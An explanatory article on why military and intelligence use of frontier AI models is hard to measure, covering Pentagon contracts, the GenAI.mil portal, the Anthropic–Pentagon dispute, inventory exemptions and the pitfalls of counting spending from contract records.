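# Opacity of military and intelligence adoption of advanced AI

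## How frontier AI entered military and intelligence work

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have used artificial intelligence for years, mostly as programs built for one job. Since about 2024 they have also used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Private companies develop these models for the commercial market. Governments license them and run some of them on secret networks that outsiders cannot inspect.

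Most public knowledge about the spread of AI comes from open sources such as surveys, company reports and published lists of incidents, but these contain little about military and intelligence work. Outsiders must rely instead on budget lines, contract texts, procurement notices, court filings and leaks. These are hard to interpret, first because "the military uses AI" can mean several things.

### Buying, access, use and reliance

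Adoption, strictly, means use in an organisation's actual work, so a signed contract alone is not adoption. A defence ministry can buy a model, or only the right to order one, without giving its staff access. Staff who have access may not use the model routinely. Even routine use does not mean that commanders or analysts rely on the model, in the sense that their decisions would turn out differently, or take longer, without it.

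The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has bought or promised to buy AI from several companies. (It has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change the legal name.) In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to four AI companies, "each with a $200M ceiling". A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. The department reached agreements with eight companies in May 2026. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, it was unclear how the department would use the tools or when staff would get them.

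Large-scale access came in December 2025 with GenAI.mil, a chatbot portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). How people use AI varies a great deal. One official interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) refuses to look at any product that the team has not run through AI at least once. Another said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home on a personal Claude subscription. That official could not build agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) on GenAI.mil, although the department had announced months earlier that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them there. Both accounts can be true of so large a workforce, but a count of logins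 would not distinguish between the two officials.

Reliance is the hardest to see. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude. Outsiders can infer from this dependence on a supplier that replacing Claude would be laborious, but they learn very little about how much weight an officer gave to Claude's answer when choosing a target or writing an assessment.

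### Purpose-built systems and general-purpose models

Military AI used to mean systems like the original Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Engineers train such a system on labelled images for a single task, and testers can score its output against human labels. A frontier model takes instructions in ordinary language, and the same model can fill in a travel form, translate an intercepted message, write code or summarise a hundred intelligence reports. With access to other software, it can also carry out a series of steps on its own.

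Uses of general-purpose models are harder to count than those of purpose-built systems. A purpose-built system usually has a programme name and a defined job, whereas users find jobs for a general-purpose model after delivery, so the purchase record names the product but not its uses. The two kinds have also been combined. Maven Smart System, a data platform from the software company Palantir, carries on the Maven name, and by July 2025 CDAO listed it among the platforms with generative models built in. A document that mentions "Maven" may therefore concern image recognition, a chatbot, or both.

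### Secret networks and the companies on them

The US government classifies information at three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. It keeps classified material on classified networks, separate from the ordinary internet. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level" according to the data they may hold. Level 5, at which GenAI.mil has run, is the highest for sensitive but unclassified material. Level 6 covers information up to secret. Federal News Network describes Level 7 as the tier for "highly restricted data", while *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes both Levels 6 and 7 as covering information only up to secret. The first account better explains why Level 7 is a separate tier.

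A second term, "national security system", is a legal category that depends on more than the network a system runs on. It covers government information systems used for intelligence, command of forces or classified work, or as part of a weapon. Many rules that bind civilian agencies do not apply to these systems.

A frontier model reaches a soldier or analyst through a chain of companies. The developer trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, runs it on approved servers. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds it into software that also holds the customer's data. The military user works in that software and may not think much about whose model it uses.

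Integrators exist partly because intelligence agencies cannot let one model take in all their information. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual solution through the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and asks about warships in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a secure library containing only documents that this analyst may read. It then passes the relevant passages to the commercial model, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems then erase the question and the answer, and the model learns nothing from the exchange. If the same analyst asked about spies in China, the search would return no documents.

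This design protects secrets, but it also divides knowledge of what the model is doing among several parties. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends when it hands over the model. It cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Government users can also reach the same model in several ways. Besides Palantir's software, they can use Ask Sage, a platform that, by German's account, has 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 US government agencies. Anyone who counted only developers' contracts would miss these users.

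### The first American agreements

Claude was the first frontier AI model to enter military and intelligence work. US intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024, and a deal that year with Palantir and Amazon Web Services put it on the Pentagon's classified networks. German reports that it remained one of very few language models approved for those networks until 2026. A federal appeals court also dates the model's use "in connection with various military operations" to 2024, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

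From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" across several mission areas. Anthropic's award was for two years. GenAI.mil opened that December with Gemini as its only model, and Claude, ChatGPT and Grok were due to follow.

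### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude never became available on GenAI.mil. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but the same two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

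According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so allowing any "lawful" use would permit too much. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

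The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on military operations and that no supplier should add its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war.

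Reasonable people can side with either party on the principle. A military that must ask a contractor's permission during an operation has a real problem, and so does a company that thinks its product will fail at a lethal task. On the factual question of sabotage, the evidence favored Anthropic, as the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The restrictions were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and it could not have detected a breach.

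On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a "supply chain risk", a legal label for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March under two statutes, so two courts have ruled on it.

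In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, writing that they appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). Her final ruling on 27 August struck down the first designation and the ban on contractors dealing with the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, but she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

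The appeals court in Washington, D.C., by contrast, left the second designation in place. It refused to suspend the designation in April and rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September by a vote of two to one. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the designation stands unless the court agrees. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

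### The replacements

Without waiting for the judges to rule, the War Department announced agreements on 1 May 2026 to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". Early reports listed seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later the same day. The department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but NVIDIA is known chiefly for chips, and Oracle and Amazon chiefly for cloud services, so the eight agreements may not give analysts eight new models.

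ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August. Ten days later, Michael said the move off Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete, with the work on Maven finished months before. Still, a formal ban does not reliably show whether agencies have stopped using a model. According to news reports filed in the California case, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, weeks after the President's order.

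There is less public information about other countries. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has published procurement notices for systems built on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Journalists have reported that the Israeli military has used commercial models through Microsoft's cloud alongside its own targeting software. In September 2025, the British Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that covers military planning and targeting.

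### Four reasons for the silence

Classification is the most obvious reason that military and intelligence use of AI is opaque. A list of the questions analysts ask a model would show an adversary what the analysts are looking for, and officials can go to prison for releasing it.

Trade secrecy, by contrast, protects the company. Prices, security designs and changes made to a model for one customer can count as confidential business information, which US officials may withhold in response to a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request even when the contract is unclassified.

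Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, known as a use case inventory. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are legally exempt, so they can leave out even a harmless use on an unclassified system.

Finally, there may be no count to disclose. Michael did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users, contracts or queries. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network, but defence contractors had built Claude into their own products "to various degrees", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After the ban, staff at the civilian health department were told to "understand dependencies", which suggests that nobody there had a full list. Whether the Pentagon had one is not known. If it did not, someone would have to do the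 count before any number could be declassified.

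## What official inventories and civilian trackers leave out

The 2025 AI use case inventories contain 3,611 entries from 56 US federal agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. None of the entries comes from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects the inventories, also lets every other agency leave out its national security uses.

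### What an entry contains

An entry describes one "use case", a specific situation in which an agency uses AI. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the agency explains what problem it wants the AI to solve, what the system produces, who supplied it, when it came into use and whether it involves personal information. Riskier uses count as "high-impact". Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must also report whether it tested the system beforehand, whether anyone independent reviewed it, whether it has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal the outcome.

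In the lists of AI uses that agencies began posting in January 2026, Government Executive counted 102 that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that named Anthropic's Claude, the latter mostly at the State Department and the health department. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic a month later, the public could already use the lists to get a rough idea of which civilian offices would have to make changes, but the Pentagon had published no such list.

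FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that most of the 3,611 listed uses were still in planning or pilot phases and that agencies had already retired about 9% of them, so the total is not a strict count of adoption. Reported growth over 2024 also depends on which count for that year is used. Government Executive's figure of 105% is based on the original count of 1,757, while FedScoop's figure of nearly 70% is based on 2,133, the count after later updates, which FedScoop had reported earlier.

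Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research and development uses but had not made major changes to how it used AI. Entries can also disappear. The FBI listed Amazon's image-analysis software Rekognition in 2023, but the Justice Department's 2024 list did not include it. Readers cannot tell whether the bureau stopped using the software or only stopped listing it. Outsiders have few ways to check a list beyond looking for signs of AI writing in the agency's own documents.

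Inventory entries also don't show how many people use a tool, so one for three lawyers counts as much as one for a whole department. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, gave a better sense of scale in a speech reported by FedScoop, saying that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

An inventory alone would not reveal much about how soldiers use frontier models. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. An agency certifies that it has such a use and need not describe each instance, unless the use is high-impact. Much of what military staff do on GenAI.mil would probably appear only as a few ticks on this list. The public would learn more from the individual entries, especially the high-impact ones.

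### How the exemption works

President Trump created both the inventory and the exemption in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for the use of AI in government. According to Access Partnership's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote the Use of Trustworthy AI*, the principles did not cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence community. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* instead describes the limit by purpose, with the principles applying to uses "other than national security and defense".

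An exemption by purpose would have left the Pentagon's payroll software on the list. An exemption by institution takes it off.

Congress required the inventory in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law for 2023. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) cites section 7225(a) of that act as the basis for the yearly inventory, and the Pentagon cites the same act for its exemption.

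In its current guidance, OMB exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from filing an inventory, whatever the purpose of their AI, and tells every other agency to leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. The second exclusion affects several civilian departments. The White House's 2024 rules for AI in national security systems covered the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury and Commerce as well as Defense. Justice published 314 entries for 2025 and Energy published 340. Either list may leave out a good deal, and the guidance does not require the departments to state how much.

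The institutional exemption extends even to medical AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, reported 367 AI uses for 2025, 215 of them high-impact. Its list includes a tool that summarises clinical data. The Pentagon also uses medical devices that contain AI, but it has no duty to list them, even though few people would call a diagnostic device a military secret.

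A civilian agency may remove a sensitive use from its public inventory if, for example, a FOIA exemption applies, but it still reports the use to OMB. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. However, agencies do not report national security uses to OMB through the inventory, so the officials who compile the government's total cannot tell from it how many are missing.

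The guidance exempts the Pentagon from the inventory but not from reporting waivers, which are written decisions to skip a required safeguard for a particular system. Only the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting waivers. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026. The Pentagon must therefore disclose which safeguards it has waived on systems it does not have to list, at least where those systems fall outside the national security category.

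Other White House technology rules make similar exceptions. A footnote in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) leaves national security systems to "other policy", such as the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), a memorandum meant to maximise transparency about government technology, opens with reporting duties for the large agencies "other than the Department of War".

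### The Pentagon's internal list

Around the end of 2024, CDAO wrote in the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* that the department was exempt from the public inventory but "maintains an internal AI use case inventory" in line with the rules for other agencies. M-24-10 was OMB's main memorandum on government AI at the time. Staff were building an initial list, which also covered medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and consulting offices across the department. CDAO had granted no waivers and did not plan to grant any for the time being.

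The statement does not give the number of entries, and CDAO did not say whether the list included classified systems. It is also unclear whether staff kept the list up to date after OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and the Pentagon reorganised CDAO that August, a few months before GenAI.mil opened. If they did, the Pentagon has something like a civilian inventory and could publish a total without starting from nothing, but if not, it may know less about its own use of AI than the health department does.

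### The first military inventory

The Pentagon has tried to count its AI at least once before, and the public knows about that attempt mainly through auditors. Congress ordered an inventory, which the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's predecessor, submitted in April 2021. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that inventory.

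The inventory had 685 items, including 135 activities from the department's information technology budget. Each item was a project or budget line that included some AI work, so one could cover several systems or a small piece of AI inside a much larger programme.

GAO left the method for compiling the inventory out of its public report because the Pentagon considered it sensitive. The center omitted all classified activities and everything paid for with operations and maintenance money because it had not fully converted the budget documents for those categories into machine-readable data. Evidently, the staff compiled the inventory by searching budget documents by computer.

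Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* gave the breakdown by service a month before GAO's public report appeared. The Army had about 232 projects, the Navy 215, the Air Force 80 and the Marine Corps 33. Other defence organisations, including the combatant commands, had about 125. Most of the work was research and development. Only 23 of the Army's projects, about 39 of the Navy's and eight of the other organisations' had procurement money. The counts exclude classified projects, so the Air Force's lower figure does not necessarily mean that it did less with AI than the Army.

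Operations and maintenance money pays for the daily running of the armed forces. Because the center left it out, its count missed even its own operating budget, though it had $278.2 million to spend that year. The same omission would matter more today, because access to a commercial chatbot is a running cost, and a count limited to research and procurement could miss much of it. AI inside weapons is also hard to find. The Pentagon's rules for the information technology budget do not require organisations to report technology embedded in weapon systems, because organisations cannot readily identify it in the budget.

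Officials told GAO that they could not estimate how many activities were missing. They also could not give a total for AI spending, because AI had no separate budget line. The center promised that a second phase would add classified work, operations and maintenance accounts, and funding data. It expected to meet Congress's remaining demands by August 2022, but the official in charge of the project warned that the information might still be incomplete.

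GAO recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan for finishing the inventory, including every requirement and milestone. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented. After an executive order on AI in October 2023, OMB asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture its AI investments. The Pentagon's answer included a roadmap with tasks, durations and completion dates, and GAO accepted this as meeting the recommendation's intent. That was fair, since GAO had asked for a plan, but "implemented" does not mean that the Pentagon completed the inventory. GAO also never asked the Pentagon to publish it.

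Congress may have received better lists since then, but the public has only the 685 items from April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. That list covers military AI from a period when most of it was purpose-built, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the spread of frontier models.

### The 2024 framework for national security systems

In October 2024, the Biden administration tried to fill part of this gap by issuing the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* alongside a presidential order, National Security Memorandum 25. The framework set rules for the AI that the civilian rules leave out. It required each agency with national security systems to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses. For each use, the agency had to describe the purpose, the expected benefits, the risks and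 how it was managing those risks.

Several kinds of use counted as high-impact by default. One was tracking a person in real time solely from biometrics, such as face recognition, for military or police action. Another was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or safety. The list also included work on dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear materials, and malicious software that could rewrite itself without human oversight. A separate Pentagon directive covered autonomous weapons.

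The inventory would mostly have excluded ordinary chatbot use. Intelligence analysis, for example, was on the default list only if AI was the "sole means" of producing and distributing a finished report. An analyst who used a frontier model to read 200 cables and then wrote the conclusions without AI would probably not have met that test, even if the model had missed a crucial cable.

Uses outside the default list counted if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks. Civilian agencies apply much the same test, with uneven results. For 2025 they listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, which she called an "extremely narrow" definition.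 Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis. Friedler suggested that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would also suit military staff work better, because a commander's decision usually rests on many inputs.

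The inventory itself was for officials. The Pentagon and the intelligence community were each to publish an unclassified yearly total of waivers, along with the number still active. Agencies also had to publish any categories they added to the lists of high-impact or prohibited uses, and their oversight officials had to publish as much of their yearly reports as secrecy allowed. The waiver totals would have been a small disclosure, but they would have provided regular official figures about AI on systems for which there are otherwise none.

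The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework was written to fulfil a section of the rescinded memorandum, and it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" could mean.

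In the new memorandum, the President blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement policy tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little idea how. The President's complaint has some force against the earlier framework as a whole, with its boards, officers and assessments, but less against the inventory, which covered only the riskiest uses and was due once a year.

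Some form of inventory may return. The White House memorandum gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September 2026 (90 days) to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy is supposed to match the civilian rules where appropriate. Those rules include an inventory, so a policy that followed them closely could require a broader one than the framework did. It is unclear whether the policy has been issued. The memorandum does not specify who would receive the reports or whether the public would see any part of them.

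### Counts made outside government

Universities, companies and research groups also track AI. Among the best-known sources are Stanford University's yearly AI Index, datasets from the research group Epoch AI, and usage studies published by AI companies, such as the Anthropic Economic Index. Volunteers and researchers run public databases of AI incidents, and a panel of experts writes the International AI Safety Report with the backing of many governments. All of these sources rely on published information or a company's own records, so they can miss military and intelligence use even when no rule excludes it.

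| Tracker | Raw material | Military and intelligence use |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Published research, surveys, investment and spending data | Partly covered: contract spending can appear, but not use on classified networks |
| Epoch AI datasets | Public information on models, chips and data centres | Missing for lack of data: a commercial model has an entry, but its military users do not |
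| Company usage studies | Samples of the company's own traffic | Missing for lack of data wherever the company cannot see the traffic |
| AI incident databases | Press reports and other public accounts | Partly covered: only failures that become public |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research on general-purpose AI | Partly covered at most: limited to what researchers can publish |

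Company usage studies show the problem most clearly. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so no study of Claude conversations can sample them. Such a study can describe how students and programmers use the model, but its percentages are shares of the traffic the company can see rather than of all use, and nobody outside government can work out how much the two differ.

Secrecy probably affects Epoch AI's counts of models less. When an army licenses a commercial model, the model is usually on the public record even if the customer is not. But the counts would miss a model that a government trained in secret, or a commercial model that its developer altered for one agency and never announced.

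Incident databases record failures that become public. A customer can post a shop chatbot's made-up refund policy online the same day, but people who notice a made-up fact in an intelligence summary from a model on a classified network may commit a crime by telling a reporter. A short list of military incidents is therefore very weak evidence that the systems work well. The list is also skewed toward visible failures, because the press is far more likely to report an error that kills civilians in public view than a hundred errors in staff work.

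### Legal exclusions in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", having a military customer is not enough to exempt a system. A company that sells a frontier model to European banks still has the ordinary duties of a developer under the Act even if an army also buys the model, although the Act does not cover the army's own use.

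The Act also creates an EU register of high-risk systems. Police and border agencies register theirs in a section that the public cannot read, so at least a regulator knows about them. Purely military systems do not have to be registered.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

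Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is closer to the American inventory. Government bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Departments can withhold a record on national security grounds, but most military AI would not need that exemption because it falls outside the standard's scope. A tool that helps a headquarters plan an operation, for example, meets neither criterion.

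## US budgets and contract award records

The Pentagon must ask Congress for money and report most of what it buys, although it does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. Researchers have therefore tried to measure military AI by its cost. They work mainly from the budget justification books that the armed services send to Congress each year, databases of contract awards, and the accounts that listed companies such as Palantir must publish.

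The main public database is USAspending.gov, which takes its contract data from the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), where officials record each award and each later change to it. These records are also on SAM.gov, where companies register as government suppliers. An entry typically gives the supplier, the buying office, the date, the money committed, the place of work, codes for the industry and product, and a short description. It has no field for whether the product is used or by how many people.

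### From a search to a total

Many studies begin with a keyword search of award descriptions, so the results depend on what officials typed. *About the Data* (2025), the official guide to USAspending, warns that some descriptions consist of administrative codes or lack meaningful information. A search for "AI" would miss the purchase of a frontier model described only as "software".

The same search also catches contracts that have little to do with AI. One entry in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists $5.8 million for a consulting firm whose many duties at one defence agency include support for AI applications. A keyword search would count the whole sum as AI spending. The trade site ExecutiveGov put a $20 billion cybersecurity agreement at the top of its list of the biggest defence AI contracts of 2025, although the buyer was the Treasury.

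Searching by supplier finds contracts however they are described. Companies often sell through subsidiaries with slightly different names, such as OpenAI Public Sector LLC, so it is safer to search for the identification code that the government gives each supplier. But a supplier search counts everything the company sells. Anduril, for example, makes drones as well as AI software for them.

The researcher then has to choose whether to add up contract ceilings or obligations, which are the sums the government has legally committed so far. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), gives both figures for most of the 30 contracts it lists. Five of these contracts illustrate how much the two figures can differ.

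| Supplier and purpose | Start | Obligated | Ceiling | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, software for the whole Army | July 2025 | $71 million | $10 billion | 0.7% |
| Palantir, development of Maven Smart System | June 2024 | $293 million | $1.275 billion | 23% |
| Palantir, the Army's Vantage data platform | December 2019 | $550 million | $571 million | 96% |
| Anduril, augmented reality headsets | April 2025 | $139 million | $22 billion | 0.6% |
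| Scale AI, tests of large language models | September 2024 | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |

The difference is partly due to age, since agencies have had longer to spend money on older contracts. But with a range from under 1% to 96%, no standard discount will turn a ceiling into a likely cost.

As a last step, researchers have to remove duplicates from the award records. One award can appear many times because officials add an entry for each change to it. A new contract can also replace older ones. In 2025, the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into a single agreement with a $10 billion ceiling. A researcher who added that ceiling to those of the old contracts could count some purchases twice.

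### Keyword counts

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published three articles based on searches for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in federal contract descriptions. The second, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), compared 489 new contracts with 472 older ones. It found that the value of the Pentagon's AI contracts had risen from $269 million to $4.3 billion in about a year and made up 95% of the total for all agencies.

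Both of those defence figures are ceilings, the most that agencies may spend under the contracts. The money obligated across all agencies rose much less, from $261 million to $675 million. Most of the new value came from 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each, and agencies had obligated no money under any of them. Together these 251 contracts account for $4.14 billion, or 91%, of the $4.56 billion total ceiling across government. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set the contracts at the largest amount they could authorize and meant to add money later.

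*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) extended the series to March 2026 with 1,743 more contracts. The Pentagon's ceilings had reached $90.7 billion, almost 99% of the total for all agencies. Obligations across government came to $7.2 billion. Some of this growth is real, since $7.2 billion over two and a half years is more than four times the earlier yearly rate. But obligations fell from 74% of ceilings in the first period to 15% in the second and 8% in the third, so ceilings have become a steadily worse guide to spending.

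The articles in the series also disagree about its starting point. The first, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, counted 663 contracts over five years and more than $1 billion in a single industry category. For what appears to be the same period, the later articles give 472 contracts with ceilings of $355 million. Larson and colleagues compared the five years to August 2022 with the following year, but Denford and colleagues start the second period in January 2022, which would make it about 20 months long instead of a year. Denford and colleagues also put the Pentagon's latest growth at 1,605%, but their dollar figures imply nearly 2,000%.

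The search may also have picked up some contracts because the supplier had "AI" in its name. In the older data, AI Signal Research was the top supplier by value and AI Solutions had the most contracts, 69, but both companies are known mainly for aerospace engineering. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* (2023), from a research centre at Georgetown University, used a different search and ranked ECS Federal first, with more than $78 million since 2005. The Brookings articles are good evidence that the Pentagon dominates federal AI contracting and that its commitments have grown, but their growth multiples are too unreliable to quote as a measure of adoption.

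### Company revenue and the missing total

Toh and Ayoub used procurement data to trace the defence revenue of major contractors from fiscal year 2016 to fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. Palantir's revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in fiscal year 2025, and Anduril's rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in fiscal year 2025.

Among the 100 contractors with the most defence revenue in 2025, Anduril grew fastest, with median annual growth of 143%, and Palantir ranked fifth, with 54%. Both remain small compared with traditional arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, which took in $76 billion. Palantir and Anduril together account for about 0.2% of the defence budget.

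Revenue figures for Palantir and Anduril avoid the problem of contract ceilings, but they cover more than advanced AI. Anduril's revenue includes missile interceptors and surveillance hardware, and Palantir's includes software that organises data without a frontier model. The developers of frontier models hardly appear in them. The whole department can adopt a model for less than the price of a few aircraft, so revenue growth at these two companies is weak evidence of how many officers use a chatbot.

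Toh and Ayoub do not give a total for Pentagon AI spending because the Pentagon buys AI as part of many other things. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". That figure covers whole drones and weapons, so it is far larger than the cost of the AI in them, but it excludes AI that forecasts repairs, manages supplies or handles paperwork. Defence organisations with intelligence missions may also classify some or all of their AI spending.

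The budget categories also change from year to year. Toh and Ayoub list requests labelled "AI" of $927 million for 2020, $1.1 billion for 2023 and $1.8 billion for both 2024 and 2025. For 2026 they list no "AI" request, only $200 million for automating audits, which they class as "AI-related", and the much larger figure for autonomy. The one series that might have served as a rough yearly measure therefore has no figure for 2026, the fiscal year in which the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its workforce.

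They estimate that AI-related programme costs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". This figure is best read as the size of the programmes that contain AI. Their examples include the full $22 billion ceiling for the headsets and $25 billion that Congress appropriated for the Golden Dome missile shield, most of which will presumably go on hardware.

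Keywords and company names do not isolate awards involving language models, so Drinkall (2025) selected awards by hand for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. The study mainly tests how models behave in simulated wars, but it includes an eight-entry list of US contracts to show that the Pentagon is interested in using such models to advise commanders. Drinkall marks the use of a language model as "explicit" in six entries and "inferred" in the other two, Maven Smart System and Army Vantage, which are among the Pentagon's most important data platforms.

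Separating explicit from inferred use is a sensible way to handle vague records, and other studies could copy it. However, two of the entries concern permission to run Claude and GPT-4o on classified cloud servers, not purchases. The GPT-4o entry describes clearance for "Top Secret use" at Impact Level 6, although that level covers information only up to Secret. The list shows which products the Pentagon could plausibly use to support decisions, but it contains no spending figures and cannot show whether a commander has ever received advice from one of them.

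### Following OpenAI's award

OpenAI's June 2025 award shows how much a reader can learn about a single purchase of a frontier model. The Pentagon announced the award on 16 June, and its entry in the federal procurement database is also public. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes such entries, shows the version officials last changed on 31 March 2026.

| Item | Announcement, June 2025 | Database entry, March 2026 |
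|---|---|---|
| Buying office | CDAO | CDAO |
| Maximum value | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Money obligated | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million |
| End date | July 2026 | June 2027 |
| Place of work | Washington area | Las Vegas |
| Users, tasks, model version | not given | not given |

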